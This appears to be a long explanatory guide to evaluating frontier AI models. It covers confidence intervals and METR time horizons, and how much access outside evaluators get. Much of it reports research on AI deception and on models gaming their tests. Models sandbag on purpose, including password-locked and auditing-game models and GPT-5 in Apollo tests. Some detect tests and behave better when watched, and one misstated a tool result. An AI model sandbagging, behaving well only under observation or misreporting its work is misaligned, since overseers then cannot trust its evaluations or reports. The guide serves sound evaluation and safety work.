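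A model that succeeds almost one time in 20 still has about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. After 60 attempts without a success, the evaluator can therefore exclude only success rates above 4.9%, at 95% confidence. (Three divided by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit.) Even a rate that low can be worth an attacker's money when attempts are cheap. To exclude rates above 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a success.

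This limit depends on how the runs are sorted. If 20 of the 60 failures were refusals, only 40 attempts tested the model's ability, and the limit rises to about 7.2%. The same arithmetic applies to an automated grader. If it marks 950 runs as clean, and a person reads a random 100 of them and finds no cheating, the grader could still have missed cheating in up to 3% of the 950, or about 28 runs.

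### Repeated and related tasks

The limit of 4.9% also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten tasks with six runs each. If the model always solves a given task or never does, the repeat runs add no information. The evaluator then has only ten independent failures, which rule out success rates above about 26% across tasks of that kind.

Real models are fairly close to this extreme. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks were coin flips, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 2/3. Under the standard formula for clustered samples, six runs per task would then be worth 6/(1 + 5 × 2/3), or about 1.4 independent attempts. An evaluator with money for more runs should usually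 spend it on new tasks.

Different tasks can be related too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A model that can solve one task in a family may be able to solve the others with the same method. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of 16 times.

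To calculate a confidence interval, METR randomly samples task families from its suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, allowing repeats at each step. It recalculates the time horizon from this sample, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a little over a factor of two each way. Treating every run as independent would produce a much narrower but incorrect interval.

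### What the interval leaves out

The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change the estimate for a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public ones, which make up about 15% of the suite. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. METR thinks the drop mostly reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than contamination. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

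The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which can increase *h*.

As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. So counting cheating runs as successes doesn't necessarily raise a time horizon, though it always raises a plain pass rate. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some of these curves doubled their 80% horizons.

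METR's interval also doesn't include error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true value, and that 80% of its staff's guesses are within a factor of four. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones are probably overestimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. One attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of frontier models by roughly 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

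Most of these alternatives fall within METR's published intervals, which is somewhat reassuring about the intervals and a good reason to quote them. If a developer's threshold is 10 hours, an estimate of 8 hours with an interval from 4 to 16 doesn't show that the model is below the threshold.

Intervals are less useful for comparing two results on the same tasks, because they include the variation expected from using different tasks and so can hide a real difference. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, but the old and new intervals overlapped heavily for both models. METR then compared the scores task by task and found that both models had done significantly better with the old software.

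## Test for hidden ability and for awareness of the test

METR's elicitation procedure, like AISI's, assumes that the model is trying, so evaluators take the failures that remain at the end as signs of inability. This inference fails if the model gives wrong answers on purpose, because those failures look real. The tools worked, the model had tokens left, and the mistake was plausible. A bigger budget won't raise the score, so the score curve flattens and the evaluator stops, in line with the stopping rules.

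Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. People often confuse the two. They fear a case that combines them, in which a model notices the test, infers that a high score would bring restrictions, and holds back. But either can occur without the other. A model may recognise a test and still do its best, and it can also underperform without recognising a test. For example, researchers have built a model that does worse on hacking tasks whenever the list of tools has four-space indentation.

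A model's awareness that it is being tested matters in a capability test only if the model then holds back or cheats. In a propensity test, awareness alone puts the result in doubt, because the model may behave well only when it expects to be watched. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

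### Models with a password

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows their true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tuned a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. A tester without the password sees a weak model, but the researchers can use the password to measure what the tester missed.

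They then tried to recover the ability without the password, on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single correct answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Answers from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tried to bring out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude.

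An evaluator who has no correct answers to train on, but can recognise one, can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the programming ability. It did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it, because training can only reward correct answers that the model produces. One of the methods used 640 attempts in each round of training, so if a locked model gets 1 problem in 1,000 right, more than half of the rounds will contain no correct answer.

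*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a training method called circuit-breaking, which interferes with a model's internal processing, to make the hidden ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the ability, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. These results favor fine-tuning whenever possible, which evaluators who can only send prompts can't do.

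### A blind test with five models

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the model had the ability they were looking for. A real evaluator has to decide whether a model that performs poorly is hiding an ability or lacks it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to study this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. The blue team had the weights, the test results, and a small honest model, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison. They worked for 160 person-hours without training the models, and then for 80 more with training allowed.

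The first sandbagger, Cedar, imitated Llama-3.1-8B on almost everything unless it was given a password. The second, Oak, which was the model that reacted to indentation, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks. The red team gave some of the models odd habits to distract the blue team. Baobab, an honest model, overused double negatives, and Maple, another honest model, sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The last honest model, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look bigger.

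In the first phase, the blue team classified one model out of five correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, including Yew, which they were using as their standard of honesty. They also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training allowed, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five honest without testing them.

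| Technique | Result on the sandbaggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar; found ambiguous signs in Oak | Many |
| Trying different prompts | Missed Cedar; raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points | Some honest models improved more than Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar; no use on Oak | Double negatives set them off |
| Adding noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | The same models also gained when unlocked |
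| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | None, but most scores fell |
| Training on one correct answer from a different task | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | The honest comparison model gained up to 10 points |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Recovered the full ability of both | Some honest models gained about 10 points, and more at noughts and crosses |

Cedar was hard to detect because it had learned from a real weak model and made the same kinds of mistakes. The honest models also looked suspicious to anyone searching for hidden ability. For example, an AI tool for reading transcripts wrongly flagged Baobab, partly because its score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to 50%.

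A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The blue team trained its probes on activations from models told to play honest or dishonest characters. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks, which was the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team didn't trust the probes because it had seen them react to harmless habits. Such probes might be no more reliable elsewhere, since *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research in which they varied from model to model and generalised poorly across kinds of deception.

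Neither Cedar nor Oak improved at all after anti-refusal training. This matters for ordinary capability tests because anti-refusal training is one way to make a helpful-only model, and evaluators might assume that a model that never refuses is also performing at its full ability. Anti-refusal training had recovered hidden ability in earlier studies, but those studies used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

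Oak's results also show why the example has to come from the task under test. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from one subject could unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. But those models had hidden abilities in every subject. Examples from a subject where the model had no hidden ability helped little, and Oak's only hidden ability was in capture-the-flag tasks. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on a capture-the-flag example. When the researchers trained it on a single one after the game, its score rose by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the example must also have improved Oak in other ways.

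### Remove the sandbagging or prove it

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the evaluator doesn't need to know why its score went up. If a model that isn't deliberately underperforming gains 10 points from one worked example, the first test under-elicited it, and the higher score is the better estimate of what a determined user could get. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the tested tasks as a precaution, whether or not they suspect deliberate underperformance.

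Improvement alone is not enough evidence to accuse a model of sandbagging, because honest models improve too. Possible sandbagging is still worth investigating, since a model that deceives its testers is a serious problem whatever its score.

The precaution works only if someone has correct answers to train the model on. These are hard to get for open-ended research and may be impossible to get once a model can do things its testers can't. Training on examples written by one model can also disrupt another model's reasoning style. A model might also perform well on anything that looks like training but keep holding back elsewhere. For those tasks, evaluators have no method that has passed a test like this one.

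### Whether real sandbaggers would resemble Cedar

Cedar's makers built it to fail automatically, so critics can reasonably doubt that results from such a model apply well to one that learned to sandbag by itself. A model that learned this by itself would have to work out during the test whether to fail, on which questions, and how to make the mistakes convincing.

Both groups of researchers accept this, and the difference could make hidden abilities either easier or harder to find. A model that has to plan its failures may do so in its chain of thought, where a reader can find the plan. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag reliably without being detected unless somebody trained them to, though they don't guarantee it. But a model with a reason to hide an ability might resist attempts to elicit it. Greenblatt and colleagues also suspect that the hidden abilities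 in their experiments were unusually easy to elicit, because they had just trained the models to use them.

In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch in the locked state on a toy task and compared them with models locked by later fine-tuning. The models trained from scratch needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still not many, which is mildly reassuring, but results on a toy task are weak evidence about a frontier model.

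The best reply to the critics is that these experiments test the detection methods and don't measure how often models sandbag. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can see when a method fails. Prompting and transcript reading missed Cedar, so a clean result from either can't rule out another model like it. The successes are less certain to carry over, since a model that learned to sandbag by itself might not stop sandbagging after one example. The experiments do closely resemble one real possibility, which is that a developer could train a model to fail outsiders' tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

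In a less artificial case, GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid having its capabilities removed, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo had not trained it to do this, but the scenarios supplied a motive, and the goals in the prompt strongly affected how deceptive it was.

### What Apollo found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the model was its first not to sandbag on any of the tasks Apollo uses to test for sandbagging. In one set of tasks, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. On two other sets, it scored 100% both with and without such a reason.

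When the tasks gave the model a reason to fail, its written reasoning in 52% of samples showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, and in some it called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". In the comparison condition, which gave no such reason, 0% of samples showed these signs.

GPT-5.5's score of 99.6% shows that it could answer nearly all the questions. Awareness of the test doesn't change this, because recognising a test doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. The score also shows that the model didn't sandbag in this scenario, but it is much weaker evidence about what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the stakes were real, because a model that recognises a test for sandbagging has an obvious reason to answer correctly.

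The rate of stated suspicion was 0% with the bare questions and 52% with the added incentive, so the incentive must have caused the suspicion. Apollo now knows which part of the scenario to rewrite. The comparison doesn't show that suspicion changed any answers.

GPT-5.5 answered only 0.4% of the questions wrongly. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model still got over 99% of those right. It therefore didn't need to state suspicion to answer honestly. But it may have noticed the test without saying so, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5.5 is more honest than its predecessors or better at spotting tests. Across Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 stated that awareness in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

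Apollo gave up on assessing a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's account that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Stopping there was probably the right decision, though it is less satisfying than a score.

Ordinary training seems to make the problem worse. OpenAI found that its o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training continued, even in games. Training on material that resembles the tests has a stronger effect. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that on a set of tests very similar to ones Anthropic had trained it on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its later training.

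### Three ways to measure awareness

**Asking the model.** Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test transcripts and real ones, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Of each company's models, the newest did best.

These figures depend on choices that earlier studies overlooked. Real transcripts written by Claude models looked more real to every judge, so a model's apparent awareness depends partly on whose transcripts the researchers use. It also depends on how the question is worded. A fixed set of questions that worked well on one model understated awareness in others by up to 8 points on the same scale. More fundamentally, asking a model whether something is a test suggests the idea to it, so the answer shows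 what the model can recognise when prompted, which may be much more than it notices while working.

Evaluators can instead **read the chain of thought** for unprompted remarks about being tested, as Apollo did. This gives a lower bound on awareness, which can be very low. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models.

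| Model | Recognised a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The two measures nearly agree for Opus 4.5 but differ by a factor of about 20 for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the reasoning would have reported that awareness fell by four-fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when recognition had more than tripled.

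**Reading a model's internals** might close that gap. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could tell test prompts from real conversations in all six open-weight models they studied, although at least 94% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. But prompt by prompt, the correlation between the probe's reading and what the model wrote never reached 0.2, roughly what a random direction in the model's activations produced. A probe can separate exam questions from casual chat because they look different, which doesn't show that the model recognised any particular question as a test.

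Donnelly and colleagues tried to check this directly. They trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. The training included 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way. Using the sign as the record of when the model recognised a test, they tried ten probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the sign reliably.

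The answer key also has faults. The model produced the sign on 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam. But on two sets of agent tasks it produced the sign in only 6.3% and 0.4% of runs, even after the researchers had told it that this was an evaluation. Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the key. Even so, if a probe detects no awareness of the test, an evaluator shouldn't treat that as evidence that the model has none.

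### More realistic tests

Even if evaluators can't reliably tell when a model suspects it is being tested, they can make the test more realistic. Many propensity tests now use Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and simulates the user and computer system that the tested model interacts with. These scenarios are often unconvincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model compare each scenario with a real transcript and pick the more realistic one. GPT-5.5 picked the invented scenario 1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

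Their first remedy is to draft each step of the scenario several times, have a copy of the tested model criticise the drafts, and use the most convincing one. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Their second remedy, for programming tasks, is to run the tested model inside the agent software that customers use, which raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Despite these gains, the strongest models still spot the fake almost every time. Copies of the tested model also served as both critic and judge, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scenario to one judge's preferences.

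As the scenarios became more realistic, they also drifted from what the evaluators had meant to test, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used the same amount of compute for longer searches for bad behaviour, they found more of it, but the scenarios were less realistic.

The realistic versions also changed the results, in different directions. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse. It refused the blatantly harmful requests in the crude scenarios but often complied when the harm was hidden in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better, because much of its bad behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios rarely provoked. Since the situations themselves had changed, the results can't show how much of either shift came from reduced awareness of being tested.

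Real work is a better starting point for a test than an invented scenario. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues recorded sessions, then compares the realism of the continuation with that of the original to check whether the test has made the session less realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reruns tasks from AISI staff's own use of Claude Code in the test environment. This separates a model's suspicion of being tested that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the set-up. Suspicion caused by the set-up makes the test unrepresentative, but a real task that makes a model suspicious will probably do so in normal use too, so the test is still a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

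None of this helps much with capability tests, because exam questions will always be recognizable as tests. For those, evaluators have to rely on training the model on correct answers.

### Changing what the model notices

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested instead of avoiding it. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in normal use. Steering then made it write code in tests as it would in normal use. They computed the steering pattern from the original model, before this training, so the method doesn't require a clean example of the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Steering has also shown some promise against sandbagging. In Nguyen's *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*,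 steering against features linked to testing recovered part of an ability that a model was hiding.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. In the passage that Ivanov quotes, suppressing one pattern linked to testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested. Random patterns used as controls had much smaller effects, so some of the model's good behaviour in tests may have depended on recognising the tests. But the other awareness patterns also had much smaller effects, and the one that had a larger effect may have altered something besides awareness. Strong steering also damages a model's general abilities. Heidari and colleagues steered one model so strongly that it returned empty answers, and such a model would look harmless or incompetent only because it was damaged. Random patterns of the same strength are therefore an essential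 control.

Evaluators without that access can instead tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers, and repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell sharply in almost every model tested. If the models had already assumed they were in a test, the note should have made little difference, so the original result was probably not a product of awareness. This inference isn't certain, because a model may also take the note as a hint to behave well. The check takes one extra run and is most useful when the note changes the result. If nothing changes, the model may have recognised the test from the start, or its behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested.

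## Decide what access the evaluator needs

An evaluator can't fine-tune or steer a model it can reach only through a chat window. Most methods for finding hidden ability depend on the access the developer agrees to provide, and developers have usually decided by themselves how much to give. An evaluator can negotiate better if it first works out which error in the result would matter most, then asks for the access that could expose that error.

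*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information and time. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model, from sending it questions to changing its internals. Information is what the company reveals about how it trained, tested and protected the model.

More model access, information or time can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see output probabilities learns more from each run, which helps when time is short. But a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them. And even a full account of the training data is unlikely to reveal a back door that an evaluator could find only by looking inside the model.

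### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal results, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
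| 2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each word, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool configurations and settings, a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | All internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator chooses, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, harness design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the result, or cases where technology can protect the company's secrets |

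Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Level 1 gives evaluators 20 business days, which is more than most outside evaluators have had. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given anyone longer, but they think companies could already provide Level 2.

The line between a "significant" jump and a step change is vague. The other condition for Level 3, that the decision to release depends on the evaluation, is easier to apply.

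The labels can also cause confusion because papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data and documents. An evaluator should therefore list each kind of access it needs in the agreement instead of asking for "grey-box access".

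### What each kind of model access reveals

Testing the **public product** exposes no secrets, because anyone can use it. It can show that a company has overstated how strong its safeguards are. It is a poor way to measure what the model can do, since filters may block the dangerous tasks and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable score. The public will also already have access to the model by the time tests find a danger.

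**Early access** lets an evaluator find a danger while the company can still delay the release. It also exposes an unreleased product to the evaluator and the evaluator's test questions to the company. The model may change before release, so the evaluator should repeat some tests on the released version. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later found that its results seemed to hold for the final model.

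A **helpful-only version** lets the evaluator tell refusal from inability. When AISI gave three Claude models tasks in AI safety research, Sonnet 4.5 refused in 62% of interactions, Opus 4.5 in 60% and Opus 4.6 in 26%, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. A tester who scored refusals as failures could have mistaken Opus 4.6's greater willingness for greater skill. However, a malicious evaluator, or someone who had hacked an honest one, could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Testing it also can't show how the public version tends to behave.

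The **chain of thought** may show that a model cheated, failed on purpose or suspected a test. An evaluator who can edit the reasoning can also measure how that suspicion affects the model's behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed its remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. However, raw reasoning is also valuable to competitors, who could train their own models on it.

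**Output probabilities** help evaluators measure behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. If a dangerous reply is five tokens long and the model gives each successive token a probability of 10%, the chance of the whole reply is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who could only sample answers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the interface gives probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can enter the reply and multiply the five probabilities. The result applies only to that exact wording, and the method is little use for agent tasks with thousands of steps. Outsiders can also use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

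**Fine-tuning** is the best check available for sandbagging and weak elicitation, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. It also shows what a thief or a customer could train the model to do. The weights can stay on the company's servers while the evaluator sends in training examples, though the company has to switch off any filter that would reject dangerous ones. The main risk is that the evaluator's examples and methods leak, which would help others bring out the same harmful skill.

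**Activations** can help explain why a model did something. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model wrote that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's staff traced the computation and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that this answer had overridden the tool's. The substitution therefore didn't look like planned deception, although someone with only the transcript might reasonably have called it a lie. Internal features linked to deception did become active just afterwards, which suggests that the model then represented its statement as misleading.

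Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to activations because these can reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found awareness in 6.5% of cases using the model's internals and in 0.8% using its written reasoning. Apollo argues that training can hide signs of awareness less easily in activations than in written reasoning. It may be right, but none of the detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tried was reliable, so a suspicious reading is only a reason to investigate. Sharing activations also makes it easier to reverse-engineer parts of the model.

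An evaluator with a copy of the **weights** can do all of this without relying on the company's interface, and can keep its test questions private. But anyone who steals that copy has the whole model. Few evaluations need a copy, because the company can run the evaluator's experiments on its own machines and send back the results.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI had arranged for Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, to analyse its models.

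Apollo Research also proposes a useful rule for negotiating access. If a company's own testers used some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show they don't need it. Under this rule alone, a company that ran no white-box tests wouldn't have to give outsiders white-box access, so Apollo rightly adds a fixed minimum level of access.

### Information that changes how to read a score

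To interpret a model's score, the evaluator needs to know roughly what was in the training data. Suppose a model does badly on virology questions. If the developer removed virology papers from the data, the model probably lacks the ability, but someone with those papers might restore it by fine-tuning. If the developer left the papers in, weak elicitation is a more likely explanation. If the papers included the test questions, even a good score would be little evidence of ability.

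A developer's internal results help an evaluator notice what its own tests missed. The simplest form is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, but METR had no way to check this. A description of the methods is more useful, and full transcripts are better still, because they let the evaluator see whether the company counted refusals as failures or gave up too early.

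Safeguard settings matter because a company may report results only with its safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would after a successful jailbreak. A filter's threshold is also easy to change. A company might test with a strict setting, then loosen it after release when biologists complain. An evaluator who knows the tested setting can say which version of the product the result covers.

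The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, is one of the easiest things to share. If the prompt forbids a topic, that may explain a failure that would otherwise look like a lack of knowledge.

### What a short window costs

In 2024 METR had access to early versions of OpenAI's o1 for less than two weeks. Many of the models' failures looked fixable, and small changes to the harness improved performance substantially. METR ran out of time before it could confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

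METR's work on GPT-4o that year shows how much capability such failures can hide. In some failed runs, the model had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its reasoning supported. METR took ten of these runs, replaced the faulty steps with new samples from the model, and let it continue. The model then succeeded in four. Finding mistakes like this takes time because somebody has to read the runs.

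Pre-deployment testing windows have mostly stayed short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the ones that companies and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and a person spot-checked it, so the details deserve some caution.

| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
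| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

Even the longest of these is a week short of 20 business days, and AISI had three business days for Opus 4.6. Companies don't have to disclose the time they allow, so these cases may not be typical.

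Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. More time would have let Apollo investigate, though it might not have settled the question. The effect of limited time is clearer with Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first checkpoint on 24 January, only 12 days before the release, and had too little time to run the new experiments it needed to give an assessment.

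Companies can reasonably object that a long window delays the release, and that the model may change while outsiders test it. Both problems shrink if the evaluators start on an earlier checkpoint and save the last few days for the final version. OpenAI's new programme goes much further. According to Mowshowitz, it has six people from Apollo working for four months, and they can see checkpoints, training data and monitoring. Unlike a longer window just before release, this arrangement also covers the company's internal use of its models.

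### The companies' case for limits

Companies worry most about their intellectual property. Evaluators often work for several competing developers, and a person who has seen one company's training methods will still know them when working for the next. Evaluators may need the same details that would help a rival. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with such dealings who called this overlap a key sticking point. Even METR's employee-level access excludes Anthropic's model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material.

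Deeper access also gives attackers more targets, because evaluators may hold working jailbreaks, details of filter weaknesses and accounts that can reach a helpful-only model. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has set up a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security experts to address this risk, described in its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

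Company staff also have to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release. The Frontier Model Forum, like Shevlane and colleagues, thinks outside assessments can't replace internal ones.

These are strong reasons to keep the weights on the company's machines and to restrict details of the training methods, but much weaker reasons to withhold the chain of thought or to allow evaluators three days instead of 20. Longer evaluations take more staff time, though a standard agreement and one employee assigned to the evaluators would reduce it.

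### Ways to protect the secrets

A controlled interface is the most practical remedy. The evaluator requests an operation, such as fine-tuning on a set of examples or reading the activations for a prompt, and the company runs it on its own servers, so the weights never leave. The company can also limit the number of requests, which makes reverse engineering harder, and close the accounts automatically when the evaluation ends. But the evaluator has to trust that the interface runs the right model, and the company can see every test question.

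On-site review suits documents better than experiments. Evaluators can read internal reports or look up filter thresholds in a supervised room and leave without copies, as auditors do in other industries. This protects the company well and needs no new technology. However, it is slow, and evaluators taking notes by hand can't run statistics on 6,000 transcripts.

Neither method keeps the evaluator's questions secret from the company. Previously, according to Google DeepMind (2026), either the evaluator had to give the company its prompts or the company had to hand over its model weights. A secure enclave is a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Running the evaluation in one could avoid both disclosures.

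*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and a set from Singapore's AI safety institute. The same group's 2024 pilot was far more limited, testing the old and tiny GPT-2 on five rows of data. In the 2026 method, the company and the evaluator first get a signed digital fingerprint of the enclave's software and check that it matches the code they expect. The company then loads its model, and the evaluator loads its prompts. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down. If either side wants to hide some of its own code, the hidden part can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

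The method still requires trust, because outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's code and the protection fails if the chip's secret keys leak. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to see the data. But in this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers, and on software they could check themselves, to hide their questions from Google.

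An overall score is also not enough for many evaluations. The two sides could agree to release transcripts as well, and they should do so for agent tasks.

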